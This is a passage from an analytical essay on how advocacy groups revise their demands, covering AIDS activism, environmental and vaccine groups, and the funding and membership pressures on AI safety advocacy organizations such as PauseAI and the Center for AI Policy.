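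Harrington's doubts predated Concorde. In April 1992 Harrington represented patients on the FDA panel that reviewed ddC, and saw no evidence that the drug was safe or effective. Harrington still voted to approve it for use with AZT, because most of the activists at a long meeting the night before had wanted that. Harrington (2001) tells this story in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, a collection of TAG's documents. Harrington's public position lagged behind private belief by more than two years.

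Hoffmann-La Roche, which made ddC, then failed to carry out the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1994 it was preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Its main evidence was a 24-week trial in 302 people, which measured CD4 counts and virus levels and was too small to show whether the drug helped people live longer.

On 16 June 1994, eight activists from TAG and three other AIDS organizations wrote to the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, urging the agency not to invite an application until there had been more discussion. They proposed a large, simple trial that would compare two doses of saquinavir with a placebo and let participants take almost any other HIV drug. The trial was intended to include 18,000 people, according to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*. Peter Staley, a founder of TAG, wrote in POZ that no AIDS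 activist had ever before said "not so fast" about a drug's approval. Kessler called the activists' appeal "an extraordinary plea" in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994) that November.

The activists' ultimate goal was still to keep people with HIV alive, but their demand had changed. They now wanted the FDA to hold back a drug it might otherwise have approved, and they wanted stronger evidence before approval. In the terms used for AI campaigns, they had strengthened their demand.

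This revision fairly clearly passes the test for being evidence-driven. The disappointing trials and Roche's broken promise came before it. The letter cited the broken promise and "five years of disappointing and contradictory research" on the older drugs, and Harrington named Concorde and the ddC trial as reasons in a 1996 essay. TAG also presented an analysis of 16 earlier trials at a meeting with Kessler in July, showing that CD4 counts had predicted survival about as well as a coin toss. The new demand fitted the evidence closely, since longer and larger trials are the obvious remedy when short trials of a marker mislead.

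Other causes are harder to find. A delay would have helped Roche's rivals, including the maker of AZT, but TAG was criticizing AZT as well. The letter brought no political reward. Personal experience did play a part. Harrington writes that "going along with majority sentiment" lost its appeal after a former partner died of AIDS in early 1994. The death helps explain why Harrington spoke out that year, but not the content of the demand.

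Activists in San Francisco had a less flattering explanation. G'dali Braverman of ACT UP/Golden Gate thought people who spent enough time on research began to think like scientists and lost sight of patients who needed an option now. Brenda Lein of Project Inform said the New York activists did not answer hotline calls from people who wanted drugs. TAG's members, many of whom had HIV themselves, rejected this. Still, the two sides had read the same trials, and the people they talked to every day may well have affected whether they were more afraid of missing a drug that worked or of taking one that didn't.

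### What the revision cost, and how it ended

Roche faxed the letter to activist groups across the country. Harrington writes that TAG became "the most unpopular AIDS organization in the country", and more than 50 groups united to defend accelerated approval. At an FDA hearing in September 1994, speakers criticized TAG for two days. Much of the anger came from the mistaken belief that TAG wanted to abolish accelerated approval. Harrington later called it a mistake not to consult other activists before sending the letter.

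For that hearing, TAG set out the conditions that would satisfy it. When Roche applied for approval a year later, Harrington (1995) went through those conditions one by one in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir*.

| Condition set in September 1994 | TAG's judgment in November 1995 |
| --- | --- |
| Trials that measure illness or survival are well under way and likely to give an answer | Met, with two trials of about 900 and 3,200 people |
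| Controlled studies show favorable changes in CD4 counts and virus levels | Met, though the effect on virus levels was weaker |
| The drug's safety is adequately known and acceptable | Little short-term harm, but long-term data "inadequate" |
| The company gives the drug to patients outside the trials | Met, but too late to supply safety data for the hearing |

Harrington concluded that Roche had "substantially met" the conditions, and Treatment Action Group (TAG) supported approval. The FDA's advisers recommended saquinavir only in combination with other drugs, but TAG would also have allowed its use alone. TAG had strengthened its demand when the evidence was bad, and it relaxed the demand 14 months later when better evidence was on the way. It had said in advance what would change its mind, and it kept its word even though the conditions were met only approximately.

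TAG got part of what it wanted. Roche rejected the 18,000-person trial but, by Harrington's account, expanded one of its main studies from 1,500 to 3,000 people. Another company, Abbott, ran a trial along lines TAG had proposed, letting patients choose their other drugs. In that trial of 1,090 people with AIDS, 4.8% of those who received Abbott's protease inhibitor, ritonavir, died, compared with 8.4% of those who received a placebo. The FDA gave the drug full approval in early 1996.

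TAG survived the quarrel. It soon joined Project Inform and ACT UP's treatment committee in petitioning for wider access to saquinavir, a step POZ described as a truce. In 1997 its board decided to move from a membership structure toward that of a conventional nonprofit, and in 1998 a foundation awarded it $100,000 a year for three years. TAG already had contacts and expertise that few activist groups could match, so it would be wrong to credit the revision with this success.

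ACT UP fared worse, but its troubles began earlier. *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, an article written in the aftermath of the split, reports that New York meetings had shrunk from thousands of people to about a hundred, and attributes the decline to deaths, racism within the group and disputes over strategy. According to a review published by Schneps Media, the historian Sarah Schulman also sees TAG's departure as a sign of ACT UP's decline. These accounts suggest that the people most engaged with the evidence may leave first, leaving the original group with fewer members who could argue for a revision. They don't show that changing a demand drives members away.

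### Was TAG right?

Harrington thinks the delay was lucky. Saquinavir reached pharmacies in December 1995, and two much stronger protease inhibitors followed within months. If it had gone on sale a year earlier, thousands of people might have taken a weak dose and developed resistance to the whole class of drugs. But nobody knew in June 1994 that the stronger drugs would arrive so soon. In May 1996 Roche reported that saquinavir prolonged the lives of people with advanced disease when they took it with an older drug. Some patients who died in 1995 might have lived long enough to receive the stronger drugs if they had been able to get saquinavir.

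Medical opinion on early treatment has also changed. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* (Geffen and Low, 2017) traces how American guidelines lowered the CD4 count at which patients should start treatment from 500 in 1987 to 350 in 2001 and 200 in 2003. The guidelines then raised it to 350 in 2007 and 500 in 2009, and removed the threshold in 2013. Concorde was one reason for the caution of the early 2000s. In 2000 Harrington co-wrote a *Lancet* article arguing for waiting until the count fell to 350. In 2015 a large international trial called START settled the question in favor of immediate treatment.

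Concorde's result was correct, but it applied to AZT alone, to which the virus soon becomes resistant. Patients in 2015 took combinations of drugs that could suppress the virus indefinitely. The activists who wanted early treatment in 1993 were wrong about AZT, although early treatment did help once these later drugs were available. A group that had permanently opposed early treatment because early AZT did not help would have been wrong by 2015.

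### Nuclear power and three kinds of environmental group

The evidence on nuclear power has been mixed, and no single trial could settle the question. Environmental groups opposed reactors because of accidents, radioactive waste and links to weapons. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while running, and this mattered more as climate change became a greater concern.

The Finnish Greens made the most complete change. They left the government in 2002 when parliament approved the country's fifth reactor, and again in 2014 over a plant that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, was to supply. In May 2022, 20 years after the first walkout, members at a party conference voted for a program that described nuclear power as sustainable and called for easier licensing of small reactors. The party reversed its demand on nuclear power but kept its aim of protecting the environment.

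Any explanation must include climate evidence, because it gives an environmental party a reason to want reactors, but it does not explain the timing. Climate scientists had already made a strong case for cutting emissions by 2002, and a stronger one by 2014, yet the party left the government both times. In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported more specific evidence that nuclear output grows in most scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C.

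Generational change explains more of the timing. Supporters of nuclear power had organized for years in the party's science and technology association, and newer members had joined a party more concerned with climate than with the reactor protests of the 1970s and 1980s. If this was the main cause, the party's position changed because different people were voting on it, and many individual Greens never changed their minds. Such a change can still follow the evidence, since newcomers form their views with more of it available, but it takes decades.

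Energy security is the hardest cause to separate from the others. Russia invaded Ukraine three months before the conference, and Finland was trying to stop buying Russian energy, which made domestic reactors more attractive. Energy security had also been a reason to oppose the 2014 project, which would have tied Finland to Rosatom. The Finnish consortium behind that project cancelled its contract in the same month as the vote. The war probably made the decision easier and the majority larger, but it cannot explain the years of internal campaigning that came before.

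Greenpeace had the same climate evidence and faced the same war, but it still opposes nuclear power. In 2023 Ia Aanstoot, an 18-year-old Swedish climate activist, publicly asked the organization to drop its opposition, without success. New generations of supporters do not automatically change a group's position. They need a way to turn their views into a decision, as the Finnish members had at their conference.

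But Greenpeace's refusal to move doesn't prove that it ignores evidence. It argues that new reactors are too slow and expensive to help the climate, and that the money would cut more emissions if governments spent it on renewable energy. Finland's experience partly supports this. Construction of the reactor approved in 2002 began in 2005 and was due to finish in 2009, but regular production started only in 2023. Meanwhile, solar and wind power became much cheaper. These facts are a good argument against building new reactors, but a much weaker one for closing reactors that already work.

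The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group known for its criticism of reactor safety, made that distinction. *The Nuclear Power Dilemma* (2018), its report on nuclear plants losing money to cheap natural gas, found that more than a third of American plants were unprofitable or due to close. If the unprofitable plants shut early and gas mostly replaced them, the power sector's carbon emissions could rise by 4% to 6% by 2035. The group recommended a carbon price or a low-carbon electricity standard, and was willing to accept temporary financial support for plants with strong safety records.

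This was a smaller change than the Finnish one, because the organization had campaigned for safer reactors, not for an immediate end to nuclear power. It kept its safety demands and added a condition under which it would support keeping a plant open. Under the advocacy coalition framework, this would be a change in a secondary aspect. The recommendation follows from the calculation about gas, so the reason for the change is easy to trace.

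Climate evidence explains why environmentalists reconsidered nuclear power, but not why the three groups reached different answers. Unlike Greenpeace, the Greens had to win votes and help govern a country that got about a third of its electricity from reactors. It is unclear how the change affected the Greens' support. They fell from 20 seats in parliament to 13 in the 2023 election, but many of their voters seem to have switched to the Social Democrats for tactical reasons.

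### Vaccines: a group that paid for its own refutation

SafeMinds, an American organization founded in 2000, campaigned on the theory that mercury in vaccines causes autism. The mercury came from thimerosal, a preservative that manufacturers had removed from nearly all routine childhood vaccines in the United States by 2001. Autism diagnoses continued to rise afterward, which counted against the theory.

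The group then helped pay for a direct test. In a study of 79 infant male macaques, Gadad and colleagues (2015) gave some of the animals vaccines, including ones with thimerosal, on schedules modeled on those for American children in the 1990s and in 2008, and gave the others saline injections. They found no autism-like social behavior or brain changes in the vaccinated animals.

SafeMinds disputed the result. It pointed to an earlier pilot study that had seemed to find differences, and its president, Sallie Bernard, argued that averages could hide a minority of animals that had reacted badly. She wanted to see the raw data, which was reasonable, and a study of 79 monkeys could miss a rare effect. But large studies of children had also found no link, and a campaign can dispute any negative result by appealing to a vulnerable minority that no study has identified.

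TAG rejected a hopeful subgroup result in the ddC trial, although its members badly wanted the drugs to work. SafeMinds, by contrast, went looking for a subgroup that supported its theory after the main result had gone against it. It kept its demand and its belief about the cause of autism, but now argued for an effect on a few people rather than a general one. By paying for research, the group had shown that it was willing to have its theory tested, but it had not committed itself to accepting the answer.

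### Polio: what a group does when it wins

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, in 1938. It paid for the care of polio patients and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. After a field trial involving about 1.8 million children, scientists announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked. Having achieved its main purpose, the foundation turned to birth defects in 1958.

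Shortly before this, the sociologist David Sills had studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). He found that many valued the organization itself and its way of working as well as the fight against polio, and thought it could take on another task. The switch took about three years and kept the national network together. If the volunteers had joined only because of polio, they would have had less reason to stay.

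This change of ultimate goal went fairly smoothly, even though that layer ought to be the hardest to move. Nobody had to admit a mistake, because the evidence confirmed that the foundation had spent its money well. Concorde, by contrast, found that a treatment activists had fought for did not help when taken early. How a group responds to good news may therefore depend on whether its members can see the news as a victory. A pause campaign could claim success if researchers used the extra time to learn how to control superintelligent AI, but it would have to admit it had been wrong if they found that the danger had never been serious.

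### Larger samples and the limits of famous cases

Larger studies suggest that stability is the norm, though few measure changes in demands directly. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for about four years and found that the terms of debate shifted noticeably on only about four of them. This finding concerns arguments more than demands, but a group that seldom meets a new way of seeing an issue has little occasion to rethink its demands.

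*There and Back Again* (Pierce and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 161 applications of the advocacy coalition framework published between 2007 and 2014. Most such studies follow one dispute in one country, and they define beliefs and learning in different ways, so together they do not show how often groups change their positions. Moyson's Belgian survey measured change over time, but in individuals' preferences, not their organizations' public demands.

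The AIDS, nuclear power, vaccine and polio campaigns cannot be used to estimate that rate either. They are famous because something unusual happened in them. A group that quietly lowered a threshold after reading a report would leave little trace, and so would one that ignored the report and dissolved. The surviving documents are also skewed toward the winners. Much of the detailed record of the saquinavir dispute, for example, comes from Harrington, who was at the center of it.

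Hindsight also makes it easier to admire TAG and criticize SafeMinds, because we now have results from the drug trials and vaccine studies. In 1994 most AIDS activists thought TAG was endangering patients, and their reasons were reasonable. A fairer standard is whether a group responded well to what it could have known at the time, though that is harder to judge and leaves more room for disagreement, as with Greenpeace.

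The AIDS activists also had an advantage that AI campaigns lack. In the Concorde trial, researchers could randomize 1,749 people and count the deaths, but nobody can run such a trial on human extinction. Even with evidence that good, activists who had read the same report disagreed about it for years.

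## Do funders decide whether a group can change its position?

The company that made AZT gave money to both Project Inform and TAG, yet the two groups drew opposite conclusions from the Concorde trial. Taking a donor's money evidently does not determine how a group will interpret the evidence. Money probably still has some effect, because most advocacy groups have nothing to sell and need donations to pay salaries.

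### How money can affect a demand

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that what an organization does depends heavily on who supplies the resources it needs to survive. Under their resource dependence theory, a supplier's power grows with the organization's need for the resource, the supplier's freedom to decide who gets it, and the lack of other sources. A donor who objects to a group's new demand can therefore close the group by withdrawing if they provide 80% of its income, but not if they provide 5%.

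The theory also suggests that public demands are exposed to this pressure because suppliers have more control over behavior they can observe. A donor can read a group's demand on its website but would struggle to check how its staff conduct a private briefing. But Pfeffer and Salancik thought organizations could resist by looking for other suppliers, building up reserves, or playing one supplier's wishes off against another's.

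Funders can affect demands through selection, conditions, anticipation and survival. Selection happens before a grant is made. A foundation that favors licensing looks for groups that already favor it, so the two agree without either having influenced the other. Conditions are the terms of a grant. They often tie the money to a project, so a group may be free to change its demand but still have to spend staff time on the old one.

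Anticipation means that a group avoids whatever it thinks a donor would dislike. The donor may never have mentioned it, and the group may have guessed wrong, so anticipation is very hard to document. Survival does not require any group to change its demand. If no funder wants to support a group's demand, the group closes, while a group with a more popular demand continues.

A group can change its demands, or keep them, because a grant requires it or because the group anticipates what funders want. Funders also affect which groups exist, since they choose which ones to support and groups without funding may close. A whole movement can therefore appear to moderate its demands although nobody in it has changed their mind.

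### Civil rights groups and their patrons

Some of the best data on funders' influence come from the American civil rights movement. In "Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights" (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines traced the outside income of seven major organizations between 1957 and 1970 to see whether militant groups had frightened donors away from the whole movement. He found that moderate groups' income rose steeply as protests and then riots spread. The National Urban League, one of the most moderate, gained a great deal of funding from foundations, corporations and government. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality lost much of their white support after they turned to Black Power in 1966.

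In "Channeling Black Insurgency" (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared foundation grants to the civil rights movement with a count of protests and other events drawn from newspaper records from the 1950s to 1980. They found that foundations followed the protests rather than starting them, and gave mainly to moderate groups and organizations run by professional staff. Jenkins and Eckert called this "channeling" because the money steered the movement toward lobbying and lawsuits. They did not think it was the main reason mass protest declined.

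Selection and survival explain most of this pattern. Donors who opposed Black Power could give to the Urban League instead of persuading the Congress of Racial Equality to drop it. But moderate leaders may also have anticipated donors' objections and left things unsaid to keep their support, which income figures would not show.

The case for direct influence is stronger in an earlier period. "The Price of Civil Rights" (2019), by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis, examines dealings between the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, in the 1920s and 1930s. The NAACP had made lynching and mob violence its priority. Francis argues that the fund used its money to move the group toward education, which later became the center of its legal work. The NAACP kept opposing lynching, so the money changed its priorities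 more than its beliefs.

### The Sierra Club and immigration

David Gelbaum, an investor, gave more than $100 million to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. In 2004 he told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had warned the club's executive director, Carl Pope, in 1994 or 1995 that if the club ever came out against immigration, "they would never get a dollar from me."

The club had earlier linked immigration levels to its goal of a stable American population. In 1996 its board adopted neutrality on immigration. Some members wanted the club to call for lower immigration and forced a ballot in 1998, but about 60% of voters chose neutrality. In 2004 candidates who favored restricting immigration ran for the board and lost heavily.

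This looks like a donor dictating policy, because the warning came before the board's decision. The change also fails the test for evidence-driven revision, because no new finding about population and the environment accounts for it. But politics in California, the club's home state, was another likely cause. In 1994 voters there had approved Proposition 187, which denied many public services to unauthorized immigrants, and the campaign had made immigration a bitter issue. Many members and staff did not want the club associated with the measure's supporters. The members who voted in 1998 presumably knew nothing of Gelbaum's warning, so it cannot explain their votes directly, though it may have affected how hard the leadership argued for neutrality.

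### The Sierra Club and natural gas

The club's second case is more useful because the club eventually changed its policy against the interests of the donors involved. Between 2007 and 2010, the club took more than $25 million from people and companies in the gas industry, mostly connected with Chesapeake Energy and its chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The money paid for a campaign against coal, which was gas's main competitor. Pope described gas at the time as a bridge from coal to renewable energy.

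| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 | The gas donations begin |
| Early 2010 | Michael Brune replaces Pope as executive director |
| August 2010 | The club ends the donations and forgoes about $30 million more |
| April 2011 | Robert Howarth and colleagues publish a study of methane leaks from shale gas |
| July 2011 | Michael Bloomberg's foundation pledges $50 million to the campaign against coal |
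| 2012 | *Time* reveals the gas donations, and the club starts a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas |

McClendon probably chose a group that already agreed with him. The club was fighting coal before he donated, and many environmentalists who took no gas money also saw gas as a bridge fuel. It is harder to tell whether the money then delayed a change of mind. The club depended on Chesapeake for its largest campaign, so it had an obvious reason not to examine gas drilling too closely, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the donations.

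The main argument for gas was that burning it produces about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal, but unburned methane is a powerful greenhouse gas. Howarth and colleagues estimated that 3.6% to 7.9% of the methane from shale wells escaped, and that over 20 years shale gas was at least 20% worse for the climate than coal. Other researchers thought these leakage figures were too high. Howarth's study appeared eight months after the club had refused the money, so it cannot have caused that decision, though it may well have shaped the 2012 campaign.

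Pressure from members came earlier, when local chapters in states with shale gas complained about drilling and polluted water while the national office praised gas. Brune later wrote that scientists and local chapters had warned the club about the risks, and that the club should not take money from an industry it needed to change. New leadership mattered too, because Brune had not negotiated the donations and could end them without admitting a personal mistake.

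The change was only partly driven by evidence, but it shows that a large donor could not stop the club from changing its position. Bloomberg's pledge made the loss easier to bear, but it came almost a year after the club had turned down the gas money. The club also had hundreds of thousands of dues-paying members. A group with one funder and no members would have found the same decision much harder.

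### A funder that rewarded bad news

Evidence Action, an American charity, ran a program in Bangladesh called No Lean Season. The program lent poor rural families about $20 to send someone to work in a city during the hungry months before the harvest. The idea came from a 2008 trial in which an incentive worth about $8.50 led 22% of households to send a migrant and let their families consume more. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, made No Lean Season one of its top charities in 2017.

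A larger trial that year found that the expanded program had not increased migration or improved families' incomes. Evidence Action published the result in 2018, stopped seeking money for the program, and agreed with GiveWell that the program should leave the list. It closed the program in 2019, partly because of the trial and partly because it had stopped working with its local partner after an allegation of improper payments.

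GiveWell publicly praised the charity for testing its own program and reporting the failure, and continued to support its other work. No Lean Season lost its funding because it lost the top rating, but the charity's reputation with its most important funder probably improved. The charity also had other programs, including deworming and safe water, so it could close one without laying off all its staff.

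Evidence Action gave up a program while relying heavily on GiveWell's recommendations, which suggests that dependence on one funder doesn't always prevent revision. GiveWell wanted to know whether the program worked. Advocacy funders would find GiveWell's approach harder to copy, because no trial can settle a dispute about extinction. A group named after its demand would also have to give up its name, whereas Evidence Action gave up only one program.

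### Who pays for AI safety advocacy

A few very rich people provide most of the money for AI safety, and most of it does not go to advocacy. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, roughly estimated in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, out of perhaps $800 million for all AI safety work. Many grants are private, so the true share could be several times higher or lower.

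| Source | Where the money comes from | Advocacy it has paid for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | A 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, worth about $665 million on FLI's books | Its own campaigns, PauseAI, PauseAI US, Encode |
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | Americans for Responsible Innovation, though far more goes to research |
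| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI | Center for AI Policy, Encode, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm |
| Small donors and members | Individual gifts and dues | PauseAI's national groups and volunteer stipends |
| AI companies and their staff | Salaries, shares and company funds | Public First and other election groups |

FLI's endowment gives it unusual freedom to change its position, because it does not have to please donors to fund next year's work. It has changed its main demand more than PauseAI has, which fits resource dependence theory. But the changes mostly followed its allies rather than new findings.

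The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded groups whose demands differ from its own. PauseAI announced its FLI grant in September 2025, a month before FLI made its own, narrower demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant and summarizes the project with the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them ..." That message could be a condition of the grant, or it could be how PauseAI US described its own work. Since the group had been making that demand for years, it is more likely that FLI chose a group that already held this position.

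Coefficient Giving's prospects depend partly on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that it funds Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, with a $36 million grant. Stan also reported that a possible $40 billion a year in future funding depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reported that one of the two, Anthropic, had gone public by late November, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth invested in AI.

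Such investments do not predict these funders' choices very well, though critics reasonably argue that funders who hold them will avoid groups that might actually slow the industry down. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, signed FLI's pause letter two years later, and paid for some of the most demanding advocacy in Washington. Funders who know and trust the staff of AI companies may have a subtler bias, sincerely preferring proposals that those companies could accept.

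Company employees do not always defend their employers' interests either. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to an industry election fund after a staff backlash. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also gave money to groups opposing that fund. One of its main opponents, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million in October to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian legislator known for AI safety bills. We cannot infer from Anthropic's support for regulation what would happen if Public First demanded a halt to Anthropic's own training runs. Public First would have the most reason to anticipate its funder's reaction in that case, which has not arisen.

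### PauseAI's narrow margin

PauseAI's total of less than $600,000 in about three years averages under $200,000 a year. In the group's mid-2026 appeal, Fournes said it needed $300,000 a year just to survive and warned that its existing funds would run out in October. With $1 million a year, PauseAI would hire a policy director and a fundraiser, so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million, it would also pay for advertising and for lobbyists in several capitals.

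The appeal partly targeted donors who did not want a pause. Da Rui and Fournes argued that organized, worried voters would help any serious safety policy, "not just a pause". Such an appeal can reduce a group's dependence without changing its demand. PauseAI kept asking governments for a pause while telling potential funders that its movement would be useful even if governments chose something else.

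The shortage had already affected the national groups. Miller explained in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that the British group cost about £100,000 a year, and that the international body had paid for all of it but could continue only until the end of June 2026. After that, the national groups were to raise their own money. PauseAI described the French group, which had more than a hundred paying members and employed its own staff, as the first to support itself.

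Small donations have raised little money in total. In one Christmas appeal, PauseAI sought €21,000 to give ten volunteers €175 a month for a year, and larger donors promised to match what the public gave. Small donations make a group less dependent on foundations, but an appeal of this size would cover less than a tenth of PauseAI's survival budget.

It is unclear how PauseAI has covered its costs since October. The wider funding shortage had not ended by 25 November, when Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded and that more money would be useful within "weeks, not months". Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, thinks scarcity can make organizations hold back when they might otherwise act.

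A lack of funding, rather than a funder's veto, may also be why PauseAI left its thresholds unchanged. It had nobody whose job was to review them.

### Did the Survival and Flourishing Fund exclude advocacy?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes groups of evaluators, called Recommenders, who decide how Tallinn's money should be spent. SFF does not make the grants itself. For 2026, it planned to recommend $20 million to $40 million across several rounds. Applicants normally have to win a small, fast "speculation grant" first, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

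In an online discussion of PauseAI's 2026 break with PauseAI US, one commenter alleged that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy, including PauseAI's, and had barred anything resembling a call for violence, even jokes by fictional characters. The commenter said that SFF had more or less told PauseAI this was why it could not get money, and that the refusal had probably made PauseAI too anxious about offending funders.

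If the allegation is true, it would involve both a condition and anticipation. But SFF's published terms for 2026 do not ban advocacy, and they invite applications for "policy advocacy" in a climate change round and "legislative advocacy" in an animal welfare round. In its FAQ, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) writes that it "doesn't target a specific type of organization" and that results vary with the people who review the applications. These documents, from spring 2026, do not address the allegation. SFF has not confirmed it, and a rule could exist in private instructions to evaluators.

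SFF's earlier record makes a long-standing ban on funding advocacy implausible. It had supported the Center for AI Policy and other lobbying groups. PauseAI US received several speculation grants, although it got nothing in the main round of 2024 and had money only until the end of that year. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, an outside copy of the grant list, records $1,635,000 in 2025 for the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public and advocates regulation. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and want an international ban on superintelligence, among the evaluators. If SFF did exclude advocacy, it must have started doing so later.

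Nonprofit applicants to SFF need charity status or a charity willing to host them, and American law limits how much charities can lobby. A lobbying organization might therefore be ineligible even without an SFF rule against advocacy.

The allegation remains unconfirmed, but SFF's procedures make such suspicions easy to form. SFF gives no feedback to applicants it rejects in its main rounds, so a rejected group has to guess whether the evaluators disliked its demand, its tone, its leader or its accounts. If it wrongly guesses that the demand was the problem, it may soften the demand to please the funder.

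### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is the clearest case for studying survival. In its 2023 launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, CAIP wrote that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years and must be ready to shut projects down. It planned to tell lawmakers openly that it was worried about extinction. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a program funded mainly by Tallinn. SFF later supported it too, so CAIP depended heavily on Tallinn's fortune through separate channels.

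CAIP's 2024 model bill would have required licenses and independent audits for the most dangerous AI systems, set security rules for hardware, and given the government emergency powers. The group knew that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill, so each year it also published a list of easier measures. The 2025 list covered whistleblower protection, better cybersecurity, and planning for frontier AI, and staff drafted a separate bill for each.

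CAIP partially relaxed its position for political reasons, adding smaller demands but keeping its most ambitious one, the main bill. Kraus wrote in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the 2025 version of the bill still included independent verification, hardware security and a dedicated federal body. In CAIP's last normal week before its money ran out, a staff member finished estimating what the bill would cost to carry out.

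CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned in the spring of 2025 that traditional donors had declined to support the group, so it would have to close unless it found funding within 30 days. It closed soon afterward. Over two years, its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to change draft bills.

It is unclear whether CAIP shut down because funders disliked its demand, since a comparison of only two groups can't separate that from other possible causes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on a wider range of AI issues and uses less alarming language, received a large grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and survived. But CAIP had also hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two members of its founding team, and people familiar with the funders blamed these problems more than the demand. Some funders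 also avoid all lobbying groups because they fear making AI a partisan issue.

CAIP's closure, whatever its cause, removed a demand from the debate. The former employee who estimated the field's advocacy spending knew of no other advocacy group then developing a full licensing bill. Advocates' demands in Congress would have looked more moderate in late 2025 than in 2024, although CAIP had never dropped its bill.

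### Would more funders make revision easier?

The usual advice is to find many funders, so that no single one can punish a change of mind. The counterargument is that each new funder is one more that might oppose the change. Both claims can be true. Suppose, for example, that each funder has a one-in-five chance of leaving if a group revises its demand, and that funders decide independently.

| | One funder | Five equal funders |
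| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that at least one leaves | 20% | 67% |
| Chance of losing more than half the budget | 20% | 6% |
| Average loss | 20% of the budget | 20% of the budget |

A group with five funders should expect a quarrel if it changes its position, but it will probably survive. Its leaders are much freer to revise than before if they can accept losing a fifth of their income. But if they try to keep every donor happy, they now have five people to consult and will probably change nothing.

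The Sierra Club's refusal of gas money supports the case for having many sources of income, and CAIP's closure shows the danger of relying on a few. But Evidence Action revised successfully while depending on one very influential funder, because that funder valued honest reporting more than favorable results. A funder's attitude to revision therefore matters at least as much as the number of funders. A grant could even promise continued support to a group that has good reasons for changing its demand.

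Small donors are not necessarily more tolerant of a change in position than foundations. Someone who gave $50 to stop superintelligence may feel cheated if the group decides that licensing would be enough. Through its matching program, SFF promises some grantees extra money in proportion to what they raise elsewhere, partly to make them more independent. But if SFF adds $2 for every $1 raised, losing a $100 donation costs the group $300, so matching also makes it more expensive to disappoint the public.

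Another difficulty for AI safety groups is that their funders may not act independently. If Tallinn, Moskovitz and Anthropic's employees all hold AI shares and read the same forums, five funders could behave much like one. Chen asked several people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher.

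Such a crash would probably come with signs that AI progress had slowed, which would give some groups a reason to relax their demands. It would also leave their donors much poorer. If a group then asked for less, it might be responding to the evidence or trying to appeal to the remaining funders, and observers couldn't tell which from the timing alone.

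## Does a membership built on shared identity make revision harder?

Members can also punish a group for changing its demand. PauseAI has little money, and volunteers do much of its work. If they disliked a new demand, they could stop volunteering, and the group would lose most of its capacity to act. This risk should be greatest where the position is part of members' identity.

### Why people join, and how they can object

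The political scientists Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson argued in "Incentive Systems" (1961) that organizations keep their members with three kinds of reward, an idea Wilson developed in *Political Organizations* (1973). Material rewards are money and things with a price. Solidary rewards, such as friendship, status and fun, come from the company of other members. Purposive rewards are the satisfaction of working for a cause. Groups that depend on purposive rewards should find it hardest to change their aims, because working for those aims is what satisfies their members.

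PauseAI's values page describes its work as partly "about making friends and feeling at home with a group". The organization plans to recruit mainly through people its members already know, and cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. McAdam compared 720 volunteers who went with 239 who applied and then withdrew. The two groups believed in the cause about equally strongly, but those who went had stronger ties to other participants.

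Members get a sense of purpose and friendships from belonging, and a changed demand threatens both. Members who think the new demand is wrong lose their sense of purpose, and if they leave they may lose friends too. Even members who agree with the change may oppose it because they don't want their friends to go.

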